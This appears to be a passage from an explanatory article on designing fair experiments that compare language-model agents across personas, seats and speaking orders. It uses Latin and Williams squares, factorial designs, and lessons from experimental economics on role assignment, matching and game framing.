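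| | Seat 1 (chair) | Seat 2 | Seat 3 | Seat 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | A, mediator | B, strategist | C, sceptic | D, newcomer |
| Run 2 | B, newcomer | A, sceptic | D, strategist | C, mediator |
| Run 3 | C, strategist | D, mediator | A, newcomer | B, sceptic |
| Run 4 | D, sceptic | C, newcomer | B, mediator | A, strategist |

One design pairs each model once with every persona and once with every seat, and places every persona in every seat. This takes four runs, which give 16 observations of individual agents.

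Suppose the overall average is 6 aggressive acts, and that model A commits 1 fewer than this and model B 1 more. The strategist prompt adds 3 acts, the sceptic prompt adds 1, the newcomer prompt removes 1 and the mediator prompt removes 3. The chair's seat adds 2, seat 2 makes no difference, and seats 3 and 4 remove 1 each. In the square, A commits 4, 6, 3 and 7 acts, an average of 5. B commits 8 acts as newcomer, 10 as strategist, 3 as mediator and 7 as sceptic, an average of 7. The gap of 2 is the true difference between the models. A team that stopped after run 1 would have seen 4 acts for A and 10 for B.

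Using only 16 observations makes random error hard to estimate. Sixteen observations allow 15 independent comparisons, which statisticians call degrees of freedom. Comparing four models uses three of them, because the deviations from the average add up to zero and the fourth follows from the other three. Personas, seats and runs also use three each, which leaves three for estimating random error. In the example from Purdue University, the four factors account for 92% of the variation in emissions, but the p-values for the individual factors range from 0.15 to 0.39, so none of their effects can be clearly distinguished from chance.

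Three degrees of freedom are also far too few to estimate interaction effects, since the interaction between four models and four personas alone has nine. The square mixes any interactions into its other results. Suppose B responds unusually strongly to the strategist prompt and commits 16 acts with it instead of 10. This combination occurs only in run 1 and seat 2, so the extra 6 acts raise the averages for B, the strategist, seat 2 and run 1 by 1.5 each. The team would conclude that seat 2 makes agents more aggressive, although the seat has no effect.

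Repeating the same four runs wouldn't correct that mistake. It's better to choose at random before each repetition which model is A, which persona takes each place in the table, and so on, so that B the strategist appears in different seats. Huang's notes give the general rule: "Block what you can, randomize everything else". Blocking here means having every model meet the same conditions equally often.

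No Graeco-Latin square exists for two or for six levels. With two, if model A is the mediator in seat 1 in the first run, it has to be the strategist in seat 2 in the second. But model B was the strategist in seat 2 in the first run, so the strategist is in seat 2 both times, and persona and seat remain confounded. For six, Gaston Tarry proved the impossibility in 1901 by going through the cases. A team with six models can use five or seven models, personas and seats instead, or assign at random without a square.

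NIST's *Hyper-Graeco-Latin square designs* describes squares that add one more factor, such as the topic of the meeting, if all factors have the same number of levels. With four levels, the extra factor uses the last three degrees of freedom, so a team would have to repeat the runs to estimate random error.

### Who speaks after whom

The committee's seats also set the speaking order, and an agent may well react to whoever has just spoken. Rotating the models through the seats controls poorly for this. In the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, B speaks directly after A three times and opens the meeting once. If A's turns provoke the next speaker into 4 extra aggressive acts, B's average rises by 3 while the averages of C and D don't change. B then looks more aggressive because it usually follows A, even though every model has had every role.

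The same problem comes up when researchers give several treatments in turn to one subject. A cow's milk yield on one diet may depend partly on the diet before it. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, worked out orders in which every treatment follows every other one equally often. For four models, numbered 0 to 3, four orders are enough:

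| Run | Speaking order | Pairs of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0132 | 01, 13, 32 |
| 2 | 1203 | 12, 20, 03 |
| 3 | 2310 | 23, 31, 10 |
| 4 | 3021 | 30, 02, 21 |

Four models make 12 ordered pairs, and each pair appears exactly once in the last column. Each model also holds each place once, so the design is a Latin square. No pair repeats because the steps in the first row all differ when counted around a circle of four: 0 to 1 is one step, 1 to 3 is two, and 3 to 2 is three. Adding 1 to every number, counting around the same circle, gives the next row.

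If model 0 is the provocative one, models 1, 2 and 3 each follow it once and get one extra act on average, so comparisons among those three remain fair. Model 0 never follows itself, so it looks one act too gentle next to the others. To correct that, the team has to include the previous speaker as a factor in its analysis, which the balanced order makes possible.

Balancing only the immediately preceding model takes as many runs as there are models if that number is even, and twice as many if it is odd, so five models take ten runs. But agents may react to everyone who has spoken so far, not only to the last speaker. Williams also gives designs that balance all the preceding models when the number of models is a prime or a power of a prime. With four models, these take 12 runs. Sailer's *williams {crossdes}* documents a free R function that prints the simpler orders.

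These counts assume that each model speaks once. If the committee speaks for another round in the same order, the last speaker of one round comes just before the first speaker of the next. With the four orders above, the pairs 20, 31, 02 and 13 then occur more often than the other eight. Using all 24 speaking orders restores the balance.

The Graeco-Latin square printed earlier isn't balanced for neighbours. In it, A speaks directly after B twice, after D once and never after C. With four models, no set of four runs can balance the neighbours and also give every model every persona and seat while the personas also move between seats. Eight runs can do this if the team runs the square as printed and then repeats it with the agents in seats 2 and 3 swapped. Over the eight runs, every model speaks directly after every other model exactly twice, and the same is true of the personas.

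### Every combination

Four models, four personas and four seats make 64 combinations, such as model A as sceptic in seat 3. A full factorial design includes all of them and needs only 16 runs, since each run contains four agents. The team can run the Graeco-Latin square four times, moving every persona prompt one step along a fixed list each time, so that the mediator becomes the strategist, the strategist the sceptic, the sceptic the newcomer and the newcomer the mediator. Each model then plays each persona in each seat once. This leaves 54 degrees of freedom for interaction effects, although 15 of them cannot be separated from differences between the 16 runs.

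Sixteen runs cover only a small share of the 576 possible assignments. They include A as sceptic in seat 3, but with only one of the 36 possible arrangements of the other three agents. Researchers need all 576 only if they want to see every agent with every possible arrangement of the others. The number grows if one model can hold several seats at once, as in TeamBench, where three models and three seats made 27 teams. On the committee, this would give 256 ways to fill the seats with models and 24 ways to place the personas, or 6,144 assignments.

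In *ExRole*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) separated job descriptions from speaking order with the kind of full factorial that needs fewer runs. Three agents search for documents to answer questions, one as researcher, one as analyst and one as verifier. They covered all 27 combinations of job, agent and stage of the conversation (early, middle or late) in nine schedules of three, and ran each schedule on 200 questions for two trained versions of the system. Knowing an agent's job improved predictions of its next action by about 19%, even when the predictions already accounted for which agent it was and the stage of the conversation. Agents searched on 97% of their turns as researcher, 86% as analyst and 61% as verifier.

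All three agents run on the same model, so the experiment separates persona from seat but doesn't test models. Answers were best when the verifier went first, followed by the researcher and the analyst, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a job's usefulness depends on when it comes. But they used a circular rotation, so their three orders only start at different points in the same cycle, in which the analyst follows the researcher and the verifier follows the analyst. They didn't test the reverse cycle.

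The number of runs in a full factorial design multiplies with each added factor. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) describes games in which two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Five models, five languages, four pairings of a cooperative or selfish persona, ten payoff sizes and ten repetitions came to 10,000 games. But each model played only against itself, so an agent's own model and its opponent's model are completely confounded. The design can show how a model responds to being told it is selfish, but not how it behaves when playing against a different model.

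### A factorial with two companies' models

*EO-Agents* (Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2026) varied which of two companies' models filled each of three roles in a system that proposes Earth science research by pairing NASA datasets. A filter scores candidate pairs, a generator turns 40 of them into hypotheses, and a judge scores each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for importance, tractability (how ready it is to carry out) and novelty. The experiment ran all eight possible assignments of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to these roles, with the same prompts and a temperature of zero throughout.

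The researchers produced four sets of 40 hypotheses, one for each pairing of filter and generator, and had both models judge all 160. Because the judge comes last, these four sets were enough to test all eight combinations of filter, generator and judge. Each judge scored every hypothesis once from its text alone and once with descriptions of the datasets, for a total of 640 judgments.

The judge's model accounted for 25.1% of the variance in importance scores, and the filter's and generator's models together accounted for 0.34%. As a judge, GPT-5.2 gave about 0.6 points more than Claude, almost regardless of which model had done the earlier work. For tractability, the judge's model accounted for 4.6% of the variance and the presence of the dataset descriptions for 15.8%. For novelty, the judge's model was again the largest single factor, at 6.0%.

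If Ghazanfari and colleagues had used fixed assignments and compared only an all-GPT system with an all-Claude one, the GPT system would have scored roughly 0.6 points higher for importance, and GPT-5.2 would have seemed to have the better ideas. Their factorial design shows that most of this difference came from GPT-5.2 judging more generously.

The generator's tiny share doesn't by itself rule out favouritism. If each judge preferred hypotheses written by its own model, these preferences would cancel out in the generator's average and appear only as an interaction between generator and judge. The steady gap of 0.6 points between the judges' scores is better evidence against favouritism, because strong favouritism would have made the gap wider for GPT's hypotheses and narrower for Claude's.

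Ghazanfari and colleagues also conclude that the ranking of the hypotheses hardly depends on the judge, since 159 of the 160 moved by no more than 2 points across the four judging conditions. But 2 points on a five-point scale can move a hypothesis from the middle to the top. Without the dataset descriptions, the two judges' importance scores correlated at only 0.35, so they could produce quite different lists of the "most important" ideas. The case for a stable ranking is stronger for tractability, where the correlation was 0.63.

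### Do design choices add up?

Latin and Graeco-Latin squares give reliable averages only if interaction effects are small. Whether they are is an empirical question, and Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, investigated it for simulated social networks. They varied seven design choices:

- the number of agents
- the base model
- the shape of the network
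- whether like-minded agents start out close together
- whether agents see their own answers to earlier opinion surveys
- whether a biased news account takes part
- the mix of user types

These choices make 1,024 combinations, and a single run took between 2 and 11 hours on a specialised processor. The researchers drew the settings at random for each of 595 runs. All the agents in a run share one base model, so the model's effect here is the effect of changing it for every agent at once.

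The base model explained the most variance in two of the four outcomes the researchers list. It explained 26.6% of the variance in how easily a classifier could tell the agents' posts from human ones, and 9.0% in how far the agents moved towards or away from consensus. The number of agents explained the most variance in how often agents changed their opinions (23.0%, compared with 20.0% for the model), but the researchers suspect this is a side effect of how they ran the surveys.

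Some choices had additive effects. Placing like-minded agents together had a similar effect on the network whichever model was used and however many agents there were. The researchers also describe the news account and the survey answers as having additive effects on how detectable the posts were, but this is a weak example because the news account had no measurable effect.

The effect of showing agents their own survey answers depended on the model and the population size. For Qwen, it moved the average change in consensus from −0.107 to −0.004, so the agents' opinions stopped drifting apart. For Minitaur, a Llama model trained on data from psychology experiments, the figure was −0.095 either way. Based on the published spreads, the difference between these two effects is roughly three standard errors, so it is probably real. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues also list Llama among the models that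 respond. Its shift, from −0.067 to +0.015, was nearly as large as Qwen's but did not meet their strict significance threshold (p = 0.014 against a limit of 0.001). Seeing their own answers made agents who changed their minds more likely to join the majority in networks of 1,024 or more, but had no clear effect in networks of 64 or 256.

The researchers acknowledge that the models began with different opinions, which is a confound in the study. On one question, Qwen agents started in almost complete agreement (0.993), and on another, Gemma agents started at 0.562. A population that already agrees has little room to move closer together, so part of the model's effect on consensus may come from these initial differences.

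For the committee, these results suggest using a Graeco-Latin square as an initial screen. If it points to a large difference between models, further runs can test whether that difference holds for each persona.

### Fractions and random draws

A fractional design is a planned selection from the full factorial. The Graeco-Latin square is one, since it uses 16 of the 64 combinations. Suppose a team studies one agent per run and lets a fifth model fill the other seats. Two models, two personas and two seats would take eight runs, and half of them might be enough:

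- A as mediator in seat 1
- A as strategist in seat 2
- B as mediator in seat 2
- B as strategist in seat 1

Both models have had both personas and both seats, so neither persona nor seat alone can favour one model. But A was the mediator in the chair and B was the mediator in seat 2. If the mediator prompt works especially well for whoever is in the chair, the result will look like a difference between A and B. Every fractional design saves runs by assuming that some interactions are negligible, and the researchers should write down which ones before the first run.

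The alternative is to draw one of the 576 assignments at random before every run. This needs no tables, works for six models as well as for four, and handles unequal numbers of models and personas. It also guards against unanticipated influences, because a model can keep the same neighbour or time of day only by chance.

After four random runs, however, a given model has a 32% chance of never having played the mediator. After 16 random runs, about 23 of the 64 combinations would still be untried, whereas 16 planned runs can cover them all. After 64 random runs, only about one would be missing. A team with only a dozen runs should therefore plan them, while a team with hundreds can rely on random assignment.

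### Models that never change places

Sometimes a full rotation isn't possible. A small model may be unable to process the chair's documents, or the team may have to use someone else's existing runs. The models can then be compared only if enough of them move between roles.

Suppose models A and B take turns as mediator and strategist, while models C and D take turns as sceptic and newcomer. The team can compare A with B and C with D, but not A with C, however many runs it does. If C and D were both 5 acts more aggressive than the team believes, and the sceptic and newcomer prompts both 5 acts gentler, every count would stay the same.

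Statisticians call a design connected when a chain of shared roles links any two models. Letting C play the mediator in some runs would connect this design, because A and C would share the mediator role, and C and D already share the sceptic's. But every comparison between the two groups would then depend on that one link. If C were unusually gentle as a mediator, that would bias the comparison of A with D, even though D never played that role. Several links are safer, because the team can check whether they give consistent results.

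Economists have the same problem with wages. A firm's wages may be high because it pays generously or because it employs people who would earn well anywhere. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis separated the two explanations in French data by following workers who changed jobs. When the same person earns more after moving to another firm, that is evidence that the new firm pays more. A group of firms that exchanges no workers with the others can't be compared with them, just as C and D couldn't be compared with the rest. In the mixed town of Emergence World, each persona had only one model, so no shared persona linked any two of the four models.

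Connected designs also let a team test more models than a run has seats. For example, a team with 13 models and four seats can number the models 0 to 12 and put models 0, 1, 3 and 9 in seats 1 to 4 for the first run. For each later run, the team adds 1 to the model number in each seat, going back to 0 after 12. After 13 runs, every model has sat in every seat once, and every pair of models has shared a run exactly once. Statisticians call this an incomplete design because no run contains all the models. The team can move the personas at random between runs so that no persona stays with one seat.

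### Choosing a design

The table lists the number of runs for one pass through each design with the four-member committee. Every design needs repeated passes to measure random error well.

| Design | Runs | Suitable when | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two models | 2 | Only two models are in dispute | Persona and seat if they move together; interaction effects |
| Latin square | 4 | Each persona belongs to a fixed seat anyway | Persona and seat; effects of the previous speaker |
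| Williams square | 4 (10 for five models) | Agents speak in turn and react to each other | Persona and seat |
| Graeco-Latin square | 4 | Runs are expensive and a first look at all three factors is enough | Interaction effects; effects of the previous speaker |
| Graeco-Latin square, repeated with seats 2 and 3 exchanged | 8 | All three factors and the speaking order matter | Many interaction effects |
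| All 64 combinations | 16 | A model may respond unusually to one persona or seat | Some interaction effects; most arrangements of the other agents |
| Random assignment in every run | Any number, preferably 64 or more | Runs are cheap, or the numbers of models, personas and seats don't match | Whatever chance leaves unbalanced |
| Incomplete design | 13 for 13 models | There are more models than seats | Most interaction effects |
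| All assignments | 576 | The question is how each agent behaves in every possible company | Settings that always come with a model |

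## What does experimental economics teach about people and roles?

Rotation is a fair test only if moving a subject to another role leaves the subject otherwise unchanged. Experimental economists have assigned people to roles in bargaining games for decades, and they have found that switching roles often does change people. People notice how they got a role, remember the one they had before, and react to what the game is called. A language model can start every run with an empty memory, which removes some of these problems, but it may have read about the game in training.

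### Luck or merit

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum such as $10 with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. The most common offer is half, even though a selfish responder would accept a single dollar and a selfish proposer therefore has no reason to offer more.

Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, a draft of their 1994 article, suspected that this apparent taste for fairness came partly from the way experimenters assign roles. In an earlier experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, pairs bargained over $14, and one member, the controller, could take $12 if they failed to agree. When chance picked the controller, all 12 pairs split the money equally, so every controller gave up at least $5. When players had to win the position in a contest,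 and the instructions said that they had earned it, only 4 of 22 pairs split equally, and the controllers took $12.52 on average.

Hoffman and colleagues used a contest to assign roles in some sessions of the ultimatum game. In these sessions, 12 subjects answered ten questions on current events and the top six became proposers. In the others, roles were simply assigned. In both kinds of session, the task was described either as dividing $10 or as a seller naming a price to a buyer. With assigned roles and the division description, more than 85% of proposers offered $4 or more. With earned roles and the sale description, fewer than 45% did. Much of that difference came from the description. The quiz detectably lowered offers under the division description (p = 0.04), but not under the sale description (p = 0.21).

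The quiz also changes three things at once. The proposers have earned their role, they are told so in the instructions (which they may take as a hint to exploit it, as Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge), and they know the most about current events. If well-informed people bargain harder, offers would fall even if nobody cared about having earned the role. Random assignment avoids the last problem, but Hoffman and colleagues argue that it isn't neutral either. People use lotteries to be fair, so subjects who get their roles by lottery may conclude that the experimenter wants them to be fair to each other.

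With language models, the lottery really can be neutral, because an agent has no information about how it got its seat unless its prompt includes it. If the prompt says "the members elected you chair", every model that takes the chair should get the same sentence. The quiz is still a problem because it ties ability to seat. Researchers do the same when they give the most demanding job to the strongest model, as Feng and colleagues did with their verifier.

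### Playing both sides

If every subject plays both roles, experimenters can compare each person's behavior in one role with that same person's behavior in the other. Burks, Carpenter and Verhoogen (2003), in *Playing both roles in the trust game*, tested whether playing both roles changes what people do. In the trust game, a sender starts with $10 and can pass any part of it to an anonymous returner. The experimenters triple the amount passed, and the returner decides how much to send back.

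The 130 participants, all students at Middlebury College, played one of three versions of the game. In the first, each person played one role. In the second, everyone played the sender and only then learned that they would also play the returner, with a different partner. In the third, everyone knew from the start that they would play both roles.

| Version | Participants | Average sent | Average share returned |
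|---|---|---|---|
| One seat each | 44 | $6.50 | 40% |
| Both seats, told after sending | 46 | $6.52 | 25% |
| Both seats, told at the start | 40 | $4.73 | 14% |

Burks and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought people about to play both roles would treat their partners as they hoped to be treated. Instead, the return on each dollar sent fell from $1.31 to 51 cents, which made sending money a losing investment. Their best guess is that people feel less responsible for a partner who has a second chance to earn, but they didn't test it. Ultimatum game experiments have had mixed results. In some, proposers who played both roles demanded more, but a survey of others found that they demanded less.

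The drop in money returned is well supported (p = 0.0002 between the first and third versions). The drop in money sent is less well supported, with p = 0.08 against the first version alone and p = 0.01 when Burks and colleagues pool the first two versions, whose senders behaved alike. They also found that subjects sent $1.74 more when one of the two experimenters, rather than the other, read out the instructions, but the effect of knowing in advance remained after they corrected for this.

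If each run starts fresh, the same model can play every role, and the agent playing the returner has no record of having been a sender and no reason to expect another turn. The problem that arises with human subjects comes back if the prompt explains the rotation ("you will swap places in the next round") or if agents carry notes from one run to the next, as they do in the AI Village.

### The same subject twice, or two subjects once

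Economists can put the same people through every condition of an experiment, called a within-subject design, or use different people for each condition, called a between-subject design. Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn explained in a 2012 article that within-subject comparisons are more precise, but an earlier condition may influence behaviour in a later one.

Testing each person in both conditions can make the estimate much more precise. Suppose people's usual offers vary with a standard deviation of $2, and each person's single offers vary around their usual one with a standard deviation of $1. If 50 people are split into two groups of 25, one for each condition, the difference between the groups has a standard error of √(2 × (4 + 1) / 25), or about 63 cents. If all 50 go through both conditions, each person's usual offer cancels out, and the standard error is √(2 × 1 / 50), or 20 cents. The first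 experiment would probably miss a true effect of 50 cents, while the second would probably detect it.

When the same people do several tasks, the order of the tasks can affect the results. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) reports an experiment in Zurich in which 188 people took a test of how much they care about other people's payoffs, then played a public goods game once, and finally played it for ten rounds. In this game, each of four players has 20 points and can put any number of them into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so each point contributed earns the group 1.6 points but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. The researchers put the ten-round game last because players saw results after every round, which could have influenced the other tasks. This order was sensible, but it means that any difference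 between the single game and the repeated one might be due to practice or fatigue.

Researchers hardly have to choose when the subject is a model. Twenty-five fresh runs in each condition all come from the same model, so differences between people add no noise. No run has been through the other condition, so there are no order effects either. In the example above, the standard error would be √(2 × 1 / 25), or 28 cents. However, all fifty runs of model A are observations of one subject. Researchers can learn a lot about A from them, but not how models in general behave.

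### A choice for every situation

If two models play as responders, and model A happens to face generous proposers while model B faces stingy ones, A will accept more offers and look more agreeable, even if both would have answered any given offer the same way. Economists can compare responders on the same set of offers by using the strategy method, in which each responder says in advance what they would do after every possible move, and the experimenters then carry out the choice that applies. Under direct response, the responder sees the actual move before choosing.

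The strategy method also collects data on rare events. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, describe a game in which 66 first movers could take a fixed payment or pass the decision to a partner. Only five passed it on. Direct response would have produced five observations of the partners, whereas the strategy method produced 66.

But people may not do what they say they would do. Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the two methods and found no difference in 16, a difference in four and mixed results in nine. This is fairly reassuring, although a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. All four clear differences came from the 13 comparisons in which subjects had to plan for at most two situations.

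Punishment was the main exception. In all five studies that measured it, subjects punished more when they reacted to an actual move than when they planned ahead, a pattern that would occur by chance one time in 32. In one study, 42% of responders paid a small amount to punish a selfish move they had just seen, but nobody chose to do so in advance.

Newer evidence makes even this exception less certain. In *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), more than 8,000 online participants played either a small ultimatum game or a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.) The strategy method didn't change how often people rejected unfair offers or rewarded cooperation, but it did reduce how often they rejected fair offers and rewarded defection,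 which the researchers interpret as fewer mistakes.

How experimenters pay for answers can also matter. According to *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method*, the two methods pose the same strategic problem if their payoffs differ only by a constant factor and a constant amount.

In comparisons between conditions, Brandts and Charness found no effect that appeared with the strategy method but not with direct response, and at least one that appeared only with direct response. An effect found with the strategy method is therefore probably not a product of the method, but a null result is weaker evidence because direct response might still show an effect.

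Researchers can do better with models by saving the conversation just before the response and continuing it once for each possible move. For offers of $0 to $10 in whole dollars, that takes 11 continuations per model. Each copy sees a single offer as if it had really been made, so it doesn't have to imagine how it would respond, and models A and B face exactly the same offers. Economists rule out presenting made-up offers to people as real because it would mean lying to subjects about what their partners did. The method works best in short games. After forty polite turns, a scripted insult from the other agent may be so out of place that the reaction to it is poor evidence of ordinary behaviour.

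### One motive at a time

In the ultimatum game, a proposer who offers $5 may be generous or may fear that the responder will reject a lower offer. Economists separate these motives with the dictator game, in which the other player has to accept whatever the first one gives. In an earlier experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 20% of dictators gave $4 or more, while 85% of proposers did in the comparable ultimatum game, so much of the proposers' apparent fairness was fear of rejection.

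Dictators might still give money because the experimenter is watching, so Hoffman and colleagues hid each dictator's choice from everyone, including the experimenter. Each dictator took an envelope to the back of the room, opened it inside a large cardboard box and decided how many of ten $1 bills to leave in it, replacing the rest with slips of paper. Two of the 14 envelopes contained only paper from the start, so an envelope returned without money did not show that the dictator had taken any. Two thirds of the 36 dictators left nothing, and only four left $3 or more. This version also moved the recipients to another room and put a student in charge of the envelopes, so privacy may not explain the whole drop in giving.

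Cox applied the same kind of subtraction to the trust game in 2004. A sender may pass on $5 in the hope of getting more back, or just so that the partner will have $15. In a dictator version nothing can come back, so only the second reason is left, and the difference between the two games measures trust. Similarly, people who give money to someone who never sent them any can't be repaying a favour. According to *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006), Cox found that expectations of a return and the wish to reciprocate accounted for only fairly small parts of the money sent and returned. Burks and colleagues take the amount sent in their experiment as a measure of trust, but if Cox is right, a good part of it is generosity. Cox's comparison is between-subject, so it gives group averages and doesn't show which senders were trusting.

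This approach suits agents well because researchers can vary the parts of a role separately while keeping the model and persona prompt the same. On the budget committee, the chair could keep the cost figures but lose control of the vote. If model A's aggressive acts as chair then fall, they depended on that power, and if B's don't, the two models respond differently to it. Researchers can't reproduce the cardboard box for agents, though. A person can see that nobody is looking, but an agent can only rely on a sentence in its prompt, and the researchers record all its output anyway.

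### Never the same partner twice

Someone who will meet the same partner again has a selfish reason to cooperate. *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) compared one-shot and repeated prisoner's dilemmas to distinguish altruism from concern for reputation. But collecting data from one game per person is slow, and people need practice, so most experimenters run many rounds and change partners between them.

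Whether people meet again depends on how experimenters change the pairs or groups. Under *stranger* matching, a computer draws new ones at random each round, so people can meet again without knowing it. The Zurich experiment did this with groups of four. With about 24 people in a session, each person had about 23 possible partners. Each person met three partners per round, or 30 over ten rounds counting repeats, so everyone met somebody at least twice. Under *perfect stranger* matching, no two people meet more than once.

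Even perfect strangers can affect each other through third parties. Suppose four proposers and four responders play four rounds:

| Round | Perfect strangers | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1–R1, P2–R2, P3–R3, P4–R4 | P1–R1, P2–R2, P3–R3, P4–R4 |
| 2 | P1–R2, P2–R1, P3–R4, P4–R3 | P1–R2, P2–R3, P3–R4, P4–R1 |
| 3 | P1–R3, P2–R4, P3–R1, P4–R2 | P1–R3, P2–R4, P3–R1, P4–R2 |
| 4 | P1–R4, P2–R3, P3–R2, P4–R1 | P1–R4, P2–R1, P3–R2, P4–R3 |

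In the middle column, nobody meets twice. But if P1 treats R1 badly in round 1, R1 may take it out on P2 in round 2, P2 on R4 in round 3, and R4 on P1 in round 4. A proposer who thinks that far ahead has a reason to behave well at the start. In the right-hand column, each proposer moves one responder along every round. P1's bad behaviour can still spread, from R1 to P4 and then to R2, but it reaches R2 in round 3, after P1 has met R2. The same holds for everyone else, so no player's behaviour can come back to them. Such rotation schemes, which Kamecke described in 1997, allow only as many rounds as there are players on each side.

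Cooperation also depends on what partners know about each other. In *Revealed Reputations in Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2011), Caleb Cox (a different Cox), Jones and colleagues had each player play five ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each against a new opponent. Their 2015 paper on the same subject reports that overall cooperation rose when first movers could see their opponent's record from an earlier experiment. A cooperative record increased trust, but a bad one didn't reduce it.

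If researchers erase agents' memories between rounds, any two agents meet as perfect strangers in every round, and eight agents can play a thousand rounds as easily as four rounds. Where agents keep their memories, as in a simulated town, one early incident can affect their behavior for a long time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, mentions a study in which GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after the other player defected once, even if that player cooperated afterwards. The score of a model like that would depend on which agent it met first. Experiments that let agents remember therefore still need a matching rule, and rotation is the safest choice when the game has two sides.

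### What the game is called

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross compared how well a player's reputation and the name of the game predicted cooperation. American students and Israeli pilots played a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the Wall Street Game or the Community Game. Beforehand, people who knew the players, such as the pilots' flight instructors, predicted who would cooperate. Their predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors, and the name had a much larger effect than they expected. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* lists a gap of 34.6 percentage points in cooperation between the two names, among 48 subjects. Ross had also worked on the 1977 quiz experiment, where observers made a similar mistake by crediting the person for an advantage that came from the assigned role.

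Later experiments found smaller effects or none. Among those in the same list, the gap was 18.5 points with 448 subjects, 10.7 points with 204, and 8.9 points in the other direction with 52. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more when playing the Wall Street Game.

The name seems to work mainly by changing what people expect of each other. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2013), in *Do people care about social context?*, found that labels made no difference in three large experiments with dictator games, where the other player's behaviour can't matter. The 2020 reversal fits this explanation, because the effect disappeared once the researchers took players' beliefs into account. If a name acts through expectations, its effect can go in either direction, depending on what a particular group associates with it.

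In the Zurich experiment, subjects played under one of four names for the game. They contributed more under the Community name than under the Wall Street name in the ten-round game, but not in the single game. Scores from the initial test of concern for others were most closely related to contributions under the Community name, while people seemed to set that concern aside under the Wall Street name. Because person and wording interacted in this way, a researcher who used only the Wall Street name might have concluded that character hardly matters.

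Models are sensitive to wording as well. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT models played the same ten-round public goods game in English and in Vietnamese. Cooperation started at roughly 40–60% and fell faster in Vietnamese. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* cites earlier findings that the effect of language is sometimes about as large as the difference between models. Some models are also more sensitive than others. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), Lorè and Heydari found that GPT-4's choices depended more on the structure of a game and GPT-3.5's more on the story around it, though the story had some effect on every model they tested. Those models are long out of date, but the pattern is another interaction, this time between model and wording, which a comparison using a single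 description of the game can't detect. Rewriting a prompt takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to use only one.

### Games the model has read about

Economists like to recruit people who are new to a game, and none of the Zurich subjects had taken part in a public goods experiment before. No large language model is new to these games, because the training data includes textbooks and papers about them.

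Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, examined how far this affects simulated societies. They audited 42 studies and could assess 34 of them against six criteria, whose initials form the name:

- *profile*: the agents differ from one another
- *interaction*: they respond to each other and not to statistics supplied by the researchers
- *memory*: they retain what happens to them
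- *minimal control*: the prompts don't dictate the result
- *unawareness*: the agents can't tell what the experiment is testing
- *realism*: the researchers compare the results with data about people

Only three studies met all six. To test unawareness, Zhou and colleagues showed the instructions from each study to five models from 2024 and 2025 and asked them what the experiment was for. The models answered correctly in 47.6% of cases, and individual models ranged from 38% to 53%. This shows that a model can often identify an experiment's purpose when asked, but not that it would think of it unprompted while playing.

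Zhou and colleagues then re-ran five experiments under stricter conditions:

| Experiment | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents believing the news fell from 56% to 33% |
| Social balance | Agents work out who is friendly with whom from conversation, without a list | Share of balanced groups fell from 61% to 34% |
| Telephone game | No instruction to pass the message on "as accurately as possible" | The message changed faster along the chain |
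| Herd effect | A discussion in place of a count of others' answers | Agents followed the majority less, and in some set-ups not at all |
| Network growth | Conversations in place of a list of how many friends each agent has | The network came closer to the pattern found on Twitter |

The fake news and telephone experiments are more about prompts than about recognition. Much of what the original studies presented as the behaviour of a society of agents came from a sentence that told the agents how to behave. Small rewordings of the fake news prompts didn't remove the effect, so it didn't depend on the exact wording. It can be hard to distinguish a persona from this sort of steering. The five models rated 65.3% of the published instructions as steering the agents too much, but they also flagged ordinary personality descriptions that human experts considered necessary.

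Experiments on social balance give the most direct evidence on recognition. In Heider's theory, three people form a balanced group if all are friends or if two friends share an enemy. A later version adds the case where all three are enemies. In the original set-up, the agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning to justify their actions. Zhou and colleagues tested the changes separately. Replacing the list with conversation made little difference, but more varied profiles lowered the share of balanced groups by 14%, and keeping the agents unaware of the theory lowered it by 26%.

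That is good evidence that recognition can change behaviour, but the size of the effect is less certain. The researchers had to hide the labels showing who was whose friend in order to hide the theory, and without those labels agents would find it harder to form balanced groups even if they tried. The original 61% may not be high, either. If the members of each pair always agree on whether they are friends, five of the eight possible patterns in a group of three count as balanced, so deciding each friendship by coin toss would produce 62.5% on average.

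Stricter conditions don't always make a finding disappear. In the network experiment, the result looked more like human data when the friend counts were hidden, and the statistical fit (R²) to the expected pattern rose from 0.56 to 0.93.

For a comparison between models, the gap between 38% and 53% may matter more than the average. Two models that would behave alike in an unfamiliar game could behave differently in a prisoner's dilemma because only one recognizes it from textbooks. That difference would be real, but it would reflect knowledge of game theory and might not carry over to a budget committee. Researchers can disguise the game with a new story and new payoffs, then ask each model in a separate run what the experiment seems to be testing. Since the new story may itself change behaviour, they need several disguises, each used with every model.

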